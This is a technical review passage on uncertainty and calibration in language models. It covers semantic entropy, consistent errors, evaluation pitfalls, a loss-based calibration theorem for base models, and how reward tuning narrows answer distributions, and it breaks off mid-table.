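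*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. Instruction-tuned models repeated the same made-up name in 68.4% of cases. This share would presumably be lower among all errors, because confident errors are more likely to recur. In the same experiments, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models and found 0.790, so instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the low figure. The lower temperature and the focus on confident errors may have contributed.

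Reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes a model's errors more consistent. The paper also describes an experiment by Ding (2026), who collected 265,000 answers, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that some of the agreement came from models favouring certain positions in the list, whatever the options said.

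A second model can catch some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. When Tan, Sun and colleagues added a classifier based on another model's internal activity, the AUROC for consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude on 46 GPQA questions, and both models gave their shared wrong answers with high agreement. The result is based on only 12 shared errors and isn't statistically significant. Multiple-choice questions also make overlap more likely, because two models that both miss a four-option question have only three wrong options to choose from.

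### Popular misconceptions

Consistent errors are especially likely on questions where many people believe the same falsehood, since a model may have learned it from human writing. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions. They drew five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and grouped them by entailment. The mean entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. Across four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

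Wrong answers were slightly more varied on average, but nearly all the entropies were low. If four of five sampled answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats. The mean entropy for wrong answers was 0.115, so at most 23% of them can have had an entropy that high.

The question set doesn't fully determine the result. Aichberger and colleagues' corrected formula reached 0.864 on the same questions. The two studies used different models, formulas and sampling methods, so the gap has no single obvious cause. A model that has not firmly learned a misconception may give varied answers to a question about it.

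### Disagreement without error

A high entropy can also be a false alarm. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The grouping rule put the full date and the year in separate groups, so the score flagged a confabulation even though the answers didn't conflict. Hoche and colleagues' better comparison rule is meant to prevent such mistakes. But no grouping rule can remove the spread when a prompt has several different right answers, such as "Name a city in Austria."

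An ambiguous question can have a similar effect. If someone asks "Who won the race?" without saying which race, a model may name different winners because it interprets the question differently each time. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* separates this spread from the rest. Let $z$ be one possible interpretation and $\theta$ one of several models. Let $q_{z,\theta}$ be that model's answer distribution when the question clearly means $z$, $q_\theta$ its average over interpretations, and $q$ the average over models as well. The total entropy then has three parts:

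$$H(q) = \underbrace{E\big[H(q_{z,\theta})\big]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{E\big[D(q_{z,\theta} \,\|\, q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{E\big[D(q_\theta \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{between models}}$$

Suppose we ask only one model who won "the race", which could equally well mean either of two races. If the model is certain who won each, and the winners differ, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it in the specification term. If the question is clear but the model splits evenly between two names, the total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is in the residual term. Clarifying the question would help only in the first case.

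To estimate these terms, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write five clarified versions of each input, and several models answered them. They used three groups of models: two groups of copies of a Gemma model and one group of four different models. One test used 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions from a set called AmbigQA. Another used 1,000 pairs of passages, one complete and one without the information needed to answer a question about it. The ranges below cover the three groups, and ordinary entropy is the semantic entropy of the models' pooled answers to the original input:

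| What the score had to detect | Ordinary entropy | Specification term | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 0.49–0.50 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Passages with missing information | 0.73–0.78 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Wrong answers to unambiguous AmbigQA questions | 0.77–0.84 | 0.53–0.72 | 0.72–0.81 |

Ordinary entropy could not detect ambiguous questions, probably because a model often settles on the most familiar interpretation of an ambiguous question, and can give varied answers to a clear question when it doesn't know the answer. The specification term did better, but was still far from perfect. Dividing entropy into two terms did not improve error detection, as ordinary entropy did at least as well as either term.

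The researchers call the residual term aleatoric, meaning uncertainty that a better model couldn't remove. But the unambiguous questions each have one right answer, so much of the remaining spread probably comes from missing knowledge. The specification term also depends on how well GPT-5.6 Luna predicts what a user might have meant. A poor set of clarifications would make an ambiguous question look clear, even if the answering models were unchanged.

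### Misleading evaluations

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels for right and wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a study of stated confidence in which models from six companies gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of the answers marked wrong. After a provisional review of the marking, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share of these given with high confidence fell to about 50%.

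Wrong labels can also inflate the number of consistent errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, with all its samples agreeing each time. It gets the other 50 wrong, 10 of them consistently. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers, it adds 19 apparent consistent errors, raising the total from 10 to 29. As models improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives a possible example. All four models tested answered D to a GPQA question for which the answer key lists B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

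Answer length can affect both the score and the labels. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. The entailment rule therefore separated nearly all the answers, and the entropy came close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting the final answer before grouping. If a judge is also stricter with long answers, entropy will predict the judge's verdicts even when it is unrelated to actual errors. Santilli and colleagues (2025), cited by Cho and colleagues, show that the choice of judge can substantially change how well a method appears to detect errors.

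A mixture of very easy and very hard questions can make almost any score look good. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 easy questions wrong and 80 of 100 hard ones wrong. A score that is 0 for every easy question and 1 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.85 on the whole test, but only 0.5 within each half, where every answer has the same score.

Pishehvar and colleagues found this problem in their own results. On arithmetic questions they had generated, the semantic entropy of a small model's answers predicted its errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple rule based on the number of digits and operations in the question, which did not require running the model, reached 0.839 and 0.830. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. The number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, despite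 using information from the solution. A second sample of problems gave 0.863 and 0.621. So on GSM8K, the spread of answers provided information about the model's errors that this measure of difficulty did not.

Differences between subjects cause a similar problem. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in three subject areas and found that error rates differed between areas by a factor of up to 37. With all areas combined, agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.638, while semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This reversal could arise if the area with the fewest errors also had the longest or most varied answers. Separate results for each area would show whether it did.

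The AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported also depends on their choice of test. Some of their questions came with passages containing the answer, but they withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Models missing this information are likely to make the arbitrary errors the method was designed to detect. A test in which models had the passages and still made mistakes might contain more systematic errors and give a lower AUROC.

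Small tests can also overstate how well the score predicts errors. An early test by Pishehvar and colleagues used 15 questions and gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63 for predicting when a larger model would correct a smaller one's mistake. With 100 questions, the figures fell to between 0.50 and 0.53.

### Detecting errors and measuring uncertainty

Cho and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy detects uncertainty, not incorrectness. Their results show more clearly that it fails to detect incorrectness than that it detects uncertainty. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time and may bet heavily on it. An accurate measure of this person's credence would be close to 1, so it would not reveal the mistake. An AUROC of 0.58 on popular misconceptions is therefore equally compatible with a score that measures confidence perfectly and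 with a model that repeats common phrases and has no credences at all.

To show that the score misses uncertainty, a researcher needs other evidence that the model is uncertain. Ma and colleagues describe a model that has seen little training data about a question and gives the same wrong answer five times. They treat this as uncertainty that semantic entropy misses. But a lack of training data is only a reason the model should be uncertain. The model may still be confident, as people often are about things they know little about.

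Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question gives better evidence. If a model always chooses option D, even after the researcher moves a different answer there, the agreement between its samples doesn't reflect a stable view about which answer is right. A vote share of 100% then overstates any confidence the model has in the original answer.

Evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of 11 models to separate right from wrong TruthfulQA answers, and obtained AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. In Qwen2 7B, shifting the activity along the direction they found changed the error rate from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other. The networks therefore encode something related to correctness that the spread of answers mostly does not reveal. But the researchers found the direction from labelled right and wrong answers,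 and their classifiers used answers supplied by the question set, not ones the model had produced. The signal may therefore help an outside observer recognise true answers without being the model's own degree of belief in them.

A score's success at detecting errors also doesn't show that it measures belief. The rule that counts digits and operations predicted errors on arithmetic questions about as well as semantic entropy, but it doesn't measure what a model believes. Pishehvar and colleagues also used the entropy of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to predict a 12-billion-parameter model's errors on GSM8K. The AUROC was 0.639, close to the 0.633 of the rule based on calculation steps. The spread of the small model's answers can't be the large model's credence, but it still helps predict the large model's errors, probably because the same problems are hard for both models.

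The stronger GSM8K result for the small model's own errors shows that the spread carries information about how that model handles a particular problem, but this doesn't require the model to have a belief. A calculator with a loose connection might give its most varied results on long calculations, where it is also most likely to be wrong, without being uncertain about anything. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models know when they lack knowledge but "don't know they know what they don't know". Their experiments show that an outside observer can find this information by comparing ten answers. A researcher could test separately whether the model itself can use the information by checking whether it abstains more often, or accepts worse odds, on questions where its answers vary.

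## Why base models' answer frequencies can match their accuracy

Vote share is sometimes calibrated, meaning that answers with a 60% share are right about 60% of the time. This is a stricter requirement than ranking errors well, which a score can do even if its values mean nothing as probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are usually calibrated in this sense when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, and proposed an explanation. The result is surprising because a base model learns only to predict the next token. Its training doesn't group answers by meaning or compare a group's share with how often that group is right.

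### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues start from a collapsing function, written $B$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer $z$ and returns the answer's group. Because it labels each answer separately, it always groups consistently. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers in a group $k$ gives the model's distribution over groups:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

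The group with the highest probability, $k^*$, is the model's leading answer, and its probability $v_x = \pi_x(k^*)$ is the model's confidence. Vote share is an estimate of this number. If $y$ is the reference answer, the model is calibrated relative to $B$ when, for every level of confidence $v$,

$$P\big(B(x,y) = k^* \;\big|\; v_x = v\big) = v$$

A model can be calibrated relative to one way of grouping answers and not another. In the birthplace example, grouping by city gives a confidence of about 0.6 in Graz, while grouping by country gives about 0.9 in Austria. The same question therefore counts towards the model's accuracy at a confidence of 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the grouping.

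### Calibration and the training loss

Training lowers a loss, which for a question with a reference answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that exact answer. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on each of 1,000 questions, but that answer is right on only 600. We can lower its average loss without learning anything about the individual questions.

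Take every answer in the leading group, however it is worded, and multiply its probability by 9/14, or about 0.64. Then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The leading group's share falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the share of everything else rises from 0.3 to 0.4. On the 600 questions where the reference answer is in the leading group, its probability falls by a factor of 6/7, so the loss rises by 0.154 nats. On the other 400 questions its probability rises by a factor of 4/3, so the loss falls by 0.288 nats. The average change is

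$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

The wording of the reference answer doesn't matter, because the reweighting changes the probability of every wording in a group by the same factor. If the leading answer had been right on 700 questions, the same reweighting would have raised the average loss by 0.022 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this connection is general. Their proof covers every reweighting that multiplies the leading group's probabilities by $e^{\tau(v)}$, where $\tau$ is any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level $v$. A model is perfectly calibrated relative to $B$ if and only if none of these reweightings lowers its average loss.

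The proof is short when we look at one level of confidence at a time. Take all the questions with confidence $v$, and let $a$ be the fraction on which the leading answer is right. Rescaling divides every probability by $1 - v + ve^{\tau}$, while answers in the leading group also gain the factor $e^{\tau}$. The average loss therefore changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\big(1 - v + ve^{\tau}\big) - a\tau$$

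At $\tau = 0$, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this function is $v - a$. If confidence is higher than accuracy, the slope is positive and a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if accuracy is higher, a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function curves upwards everywhere, no other value of $\tau$ gives a lower loss. The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence, which proves both directions of the theorem.

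The possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the model gets closer to calibration. With a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 69%, the best reweighting lowers the loss by only about 0.0002 nats per question, roughly a hundredth of the reduction in the example. Training therefore puts very little pressure on small errors. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which a small possible reduction in loss guarantees a small calibration error, and vice versa.

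### From the theorem to real models

The theorem alone doesn't imply that any real model is calibrated. That takes two further steps, and neither has a complete proof:

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated relative to a grouping exactly when no reweighting in the family lowers its loss | Full proof |
| Training on text leaves no reweighting that would lower the loss and that the model could easily learn | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker claim |
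| A model that can predict the group of its own answer can easily learn the reweightings | Proof that they need little extra computation, but not that training would find them |

The assumption about training comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), who had proved a similar equivalence for yes-or-no predictions. They stress that minimising a loss doesn't always produce calibration, because the model may be unable to compute the necessary correction. Logistic regression, for example, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. In one of their illustrations, the true probability of a "yes" is 0 when the input is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best-fitting curve rises through the middle region to about 0.8 at its upper end, where only half the cases are "yes".

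A deep network can compute far more corrections than logistic regression can. Błasiok and colleagues reason that if adding a few simple layers to a network would noticeably lower its loss, training would probably have found the improvement already. Training doesn't have to find the best possible model for this argument to hold, as long as it leaves no easy improvements in the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care about the share of correct labels, which could explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

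*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but weaker argument. It shows that if a model gives the texts above one fixed probability threshold more or less total probability than they have in the training data, some rescaling of those texts' probabilities would lower the loss. This check is easy to pass, since a distribution that gives every plausible text the same probability passes it without any knowledge of the language.

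Kalai and colleagues then show that a calibrated base model has to make errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never learned a person's birthday can at best spread its answers over many dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. On those questions, each answer's low share of the samples could still match the model's low accuracy.

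### Predicting an answer before writing it

The reweighting applies to complete answers, but a model has to carry it out one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the rule for doing so. Let $g$ be the probability that an answer will end up in the leading group, given the tokens written so far and the candidate for the next one. The new probability of that candidate is proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\big[\,1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g\,\big]$$

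Suppose a model's confidence in Graz is 0.7 and should be 0.6, so that $e^{\tau}$ is again 9/14. Its answer can begin with "Graz", with "Vienna", or with "She", as in "She was born in Graz":

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will name Graz | Factor before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Graz" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| "She" | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
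| "Vienna" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

Unlike "Graz" and "Vienna", the opening word "She" doesn't immediately determine the answer, so to adjust the probability of "She" correctly, the network has to predict how often a sentence that begins with it will name Graz. The network also has to compute its overall confidence before it writes anything, because $\tau$ depends on that confidence. If it can compute these quantities, the correction takes little further arithmetic.

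The full condition involves a prediction at every token. For their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues simplify it to the prediction made from the question alone, which they expect to be the hardest one. A base model should be calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if it could easily learn to predict, before writing, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

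This simplified claim suggests that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. Reasoning could break the calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Later training that minimises something other than the loss on text could also break it. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made versions of these predictions, and present their contribution as a single explanation and more conclusive tests.

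### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, most with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA).

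Every prompt contained five worked examples, which show a base model what kind of text to write. The examples called for a short answer, a complete sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1. A program extracted the final answer from most of the mathematical responses, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model extracted and compared the others. The researchers told it to keep only the most precise part of a place name, so "Graz, Austria" would become "Graz".

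Even with 50 samples, the most common answer's vote share is slightly too high on close questions, averaging 0.56 when a model splits evenly between two answers. This bias would make a model look somewhat overconfident, so it can't explain good calibration.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short answers or complete sentences. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they got more questions wrong. Complete sentences can express the same answer in many more ways than short answers can, so they should have disrupted calibration if it had depended on the probabilities of particular phrases.

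Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be. The numbers are calibration errors, which are roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Short answer | Complete sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
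| Instruction-tuned | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 is possible only if almost all the samples agree and almost all the leading answers are wrong. Overconfidence about mathematics may explain only part of this error. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned even when the prompt asked for a short answer, so the researchers discarded mathematical responses that were too long. The remaining responses may not have been typical of the model's output.

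Calibration errors are also hard to compare between models of different accuracy. If a model gives the same answer in every sample, its error is 1 minus its accuracy, so a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most about 0.05. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, conclude that fair comparisons must account for accuracy. This does little to weaken the base models' results, because many of the models had low accuracy and so could have been very overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error when base models answered directly.

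A comparison of three models with the same origin tested which kind of later training worsens calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral 7B. The second had also been trained to imitate example answers, using the same loss on text as the original training. The third was trained by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer relative to answers they reject. The first two were better calibrated, while the third was significantly miscalibrated.

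The comparison suggests that the type of loss matters more than whether a model has learned to follow instructions, though three related models are too few to settle this. The paper's 2025 abstract gives "RL instruction-tuning" as the cause of miscalibration, while the abstract of the later conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues gives "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The later wording is too broad for this comparison, because imitation is also a form of instruction tuning. The explanation doesn't predict that training on rewards must cause miscalibration, only that nothing in the theorem prevents it. A reward that depends only on whether an answer is right doesn't penalize confident errors, as Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*.

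### Why reasoning can make base models underconfident

On both mathematics datasets, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

Suppose the leading answer to each problem has a share of 0.7 and is right 95% of the time. The remaining 30% of samples contain various mistakes, such as arithmetic slips. Raising the share from 0.7 to 0.95 would reduce the loss by 0.20 nats per question, nearly nine times the reduction in the earlier example. This looks like a gain that training should have captured.

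According to Nakkiran and colleagues, the model can't favour the lines of reasoning that will reach the leading answer because it can't tell in advance which ones will. Early in a solution, a good line and one that will later contain a slip may look the same. After the slip, the model is usually heading towards a different answer. Someone with 50 finished solutions can see which answer is most common, but the model has no access to the other 49 while it writes one.

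Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident when they reasoned about GSM8K problems, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning therefore doesn't consistently make models overconfident or underconfident. It removes the reason to expect them to be calibrated, and their calibration then depends on other features of the model and the task.

A related problem affects long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of the text a model writes with the model's loss on human text. The two should match, but as the model's text gets longer, its entropy per step rises and its quality falls. Truncating the token probabilities improves the quality but raises the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can be lowered without raising the loss, provided one can fit models that predict the entropy of the text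 still to be written.

### Adapters that predict the answer distribution

The most direct test of the explanation used adapters, small sets of parameters added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues trained one for each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and the three answer styles. Each adapter had to read a GSM8K problem and immediately give the final answer the original model would have given, even if that model would have reasoned first. Its training data were 50 sampled answers to each problem, including the wrong ones.

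They then used 2,000 new problems to measure how far the adapter's predictions were from the original model's answer distribution. If $q(\cdot \mid x)$ is the adapter's distribution, the gap is

$$D\big(\pi_x \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big) = E_{k \sim \pi_x}\big[-\ln q(k \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_x)$$

averaged over problems. The last term is the original model's semantic entropy. Subtracting it means that an adapter isn't penalised because the answers are varied, only because it predicts their probabilities badly. None of this requires the right answers, so a researcher could use the gap to predict where a model will be miscalibrated without having an answer key.

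Models whose answers were easy to predict also had low calibration errors. The models with large gaps and large errors were those that reasoned step by step and the smallest model when it answered in complete sentences. The smallest model is the most informative case because the explanation correctly predicts its high calibration error, even though models generally did well when answering in complete sentences.

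The other evidence is weaker than 15 results might suggest. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and reasoning changes many things besides predictability. The measured gap may also be too large when answers are varied. If the researchers calculated entropy directly from the answer frequencies in 50 samples, their estimate would be about 0.2 nats too low for a problem with 21 possible answers, making the gap too large by the same amount. A stronger test would compare questions that the model answers without reasoning but that differ in how predictable its answers are, or make the answers to one set of questions easier to predict and see whether calibration improves.

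### From calibration to credence

Keeling and Street wrote that researchers lacked a mechanism that would make a model's credences reliably show up in its answer distribution. The work on calibration links the answer distribution to accuracy instead, and something without credences can have answer frequencies that match its accuracy. Suppose 30% of the people in a set of birthplace questions were born in Vienna, more than in any other city. A program that ignores the name in the question and answers "Vienna" 30% of the time, and every other city less often, is calibrated.

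Still, the explanation strengthens the case for sampling base models at temperature 1. Training computes the loss at that temperature, so the theorem applies to the distribution there. At temperature 0.5, a calibrated one-token choice of 60% against 40% becomes 69% against 31%, which no longer matches accuracy. The argument doesn't apply to models that developers have trained further on preferences or rewards. This is consistent with Lamb and colleagues' finding that three instruction-tuned models had better calibrated confidence at fitted temperatures than at fixed ones.

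The explanation also suggests where a mentalist might look for a credence. If it is right, a calibrated base model can easily learn to compute, before it writes, how likely it is to give its leading answer. This inner quantity could be a degree of belief, but it could also be only a forecast of the model's own words, which is all the theorem requires. The proof would be the same if the collapsing function sorted answers by their first letter instead of their meaning.

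Calibration is also a property of a set of questions, so errors in different subjects can cancel out. The mechanism should prevent obvious cases of this. For example, a model might have 40% confidence on every question but answer 70% of geography questions and 10% of chemistry questions correctly. If it can tell the subjects apart, adjusting its confidence by subject would reduce its loss by about 0.2 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that covers several datasets if the model can recognise which dataset a question comes from. Errors may still cancel out across groups of questions that the model can't tell apart.

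Even perfect calibration doesn't determine the right confidence for a single question. Suppose that with one wording, a model has 60% confidence on every question and is right on 60% of them. With another wording, it gives the same leading answers, but it has 80% confidence on half of the questions and 40% on the rest, and it is right on 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. Both sets of frequencies are calibrated. On a question from the first half, the model's confidence is 60% with one wording and 80% with the other, and calibration doesn't determine which of these, if either, is its credence. The second set is more informative, which gives a user reason to prefer it but isn't evidence that it matches the model's credences.

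The guarantee covers only the most common answer. If Graz has a share of 0.6, calibration constrains that share but not how the other 0.4 is divided among Vienna, Linz and Salzburg. Making every share accurate would involve a much larger family of reweightings, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider too large for a model to learn. Their explanation therefore supports vote share more directly than semantic entropy, which depends on all the shares.

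Dixon fits a correction to grouped probabilities, using cases where the target probabilities are known, rather than assuming they are already calibrated. In his medical illustration, phrases that call for urgent action have a total probability of 0.60, but the corrected probability that the case is urgent is 0.51. This approach treats a group's probability as a measurement that has to be checked for each use.

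This check matters most where common texts are unreliable. A base model is trained to predict what a text contains, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a popular misconception, the model can minimise its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7, which matches its frequency in the texts even though the answer is false. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their result to hold for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In the datasets they used, the reference answers were mostly what a well-informed text would say, so predicting the text usually meant predicting the correct answer.

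## How instruction tuning narrows the spread of answers

Repeated answers from instruction-tuned models tend to vary much less than those from base models, partly because training to predict text and training to maximise reward favour different answer distributions.

### Matching frequencies or picking a winner

Take a large set of birthplace questions on which a model has two candidates and no way to recognise the exceptions. Its first candidate is right on 60% of the questions and its second on the other 40%. Let $q$ be the probability with which it gives the first. Training on text minimises the expected loss $L$, while training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the expected reward $J$:

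$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q) \qquad\qquad J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where the model gives its first candidate as often as that candidate is right. The reward rises linearly with $q$ and is highest at $q = 1$. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 is right on 52% of the questions, and one that always gives its first candidate is right on 60%. Always giving the first candidate would still be best if it were right only 51% of the time, so after ideal training of this kind the answers no longer show how much more likely the first candidate was to be right than the second.

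Developers often add a penalty, the KL penalty, for moving away from the original model. The best compromise is then the target distribution that Tan and colleagues set out, in which $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing the target probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\frac{p_+(a)}{p_+(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two conclusions from this ratio. First, small differences in reward produce exponential differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward that is higher by only 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Second, if two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays as it was in the original model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in a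 theoretical model of planning tasks, where the penalty preserves some of the variety in outputs that would otherwise keep falling, but lowers training accuracy.

Without a penalty, even equally good answers can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio changes during idealised training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

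Here $a_i$ is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average reward. If two right answers have shares of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 and both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the more common right answer becomes even more common relative to the other.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few answers is unavoidable, even when all the right answers earn equal rewards. Their equation supports this only while the model still gives some worse answers. As these disappear, the advantages of the right answers shrink towards zero and the collapse slows. If every possible answer earned the same reward, the model's spread of answers would not change.

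### Indifference and doubt

A model's answers to "Name a city in Austria" can vary out of indifference, because many cities are acceptable, while its answers about a birthplace vary out of doubt. Reward training affects indifference and doubt differently. The table applies the ratio formula with $\beta = 0.1$ to two answers that start with shares of 60% and 40%:

| Request | Average rewards of the two answers | Best shares after training |
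|---|---|---|
| "Name a city in Austria", both cities equally welcome | 1 and 1 | 60% and 40% |
| The same request, with a slight preference for the first city | 1 and 0.9 | 80% and 20% |
| Birthplace questions, first candidate right 60% of the time | 0.6 and 0.4 | 92% and 8% |

In theory, instruction tuning removes most of the spread that comes from doubt and keeps the spread that comes from indifference between equally good answers. In practice, a learned reward rarely gives two answers the same score, so the spread from indifference tends to narrow too. A tuned model may always answer "Graz" because its credence in Graz is high, because it was trained to give its most likely answer even when its credence is low, or because training favored one of many acceptable cities.

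A researcher might be able to tell these cases apart by asking the model about alternative answers, but not from the sampled answers alone. After a model answers "Graz", the researcher could ask it in new conversations how confident it is that "Graz" is a correct answer and how confident it is that "Vienna" is. If the original request was to name any Austrian city, both confidences should be close to 1. If it was to name someone's birthplace, only one answer can be right, so the confidences should add up to at most 1.

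This test works only if the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers add up to no more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six instruction-tuned models about each of the four options in multiple-choice questions with one right answer. The four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked, when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it presented the option as the user's. A total of 200% therefore doesn't show that a model treats two answers as acceptable, because these models can reach that total even when only one answer can be right.

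### Sampling from a distribution and describing it

A request for a random number is unusual because no single number is right, but the user does want a spread. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It returned "42" in 78% of them. When the prompt excluded 42, it returned "37" in 52%. Each "42" is a good reply on its own, and the failure appears only when someone compares many replies, so a reward that scores one reply at a time can't penalise it.

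In one experiment, a prompt told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. With the percentages swapped, it answered B all 200 times. The model evidently used the percentages only to pick the more likely answer. The gap in its token probabilities was so large that producing the 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

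To find out when in training this behaviour develops, they tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released a version from each stage. They used five targets, such as a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, and measured the total variation distance between the target and the answers:

| Version of OLMo-2 | Mean distance from the target |
|---|---|
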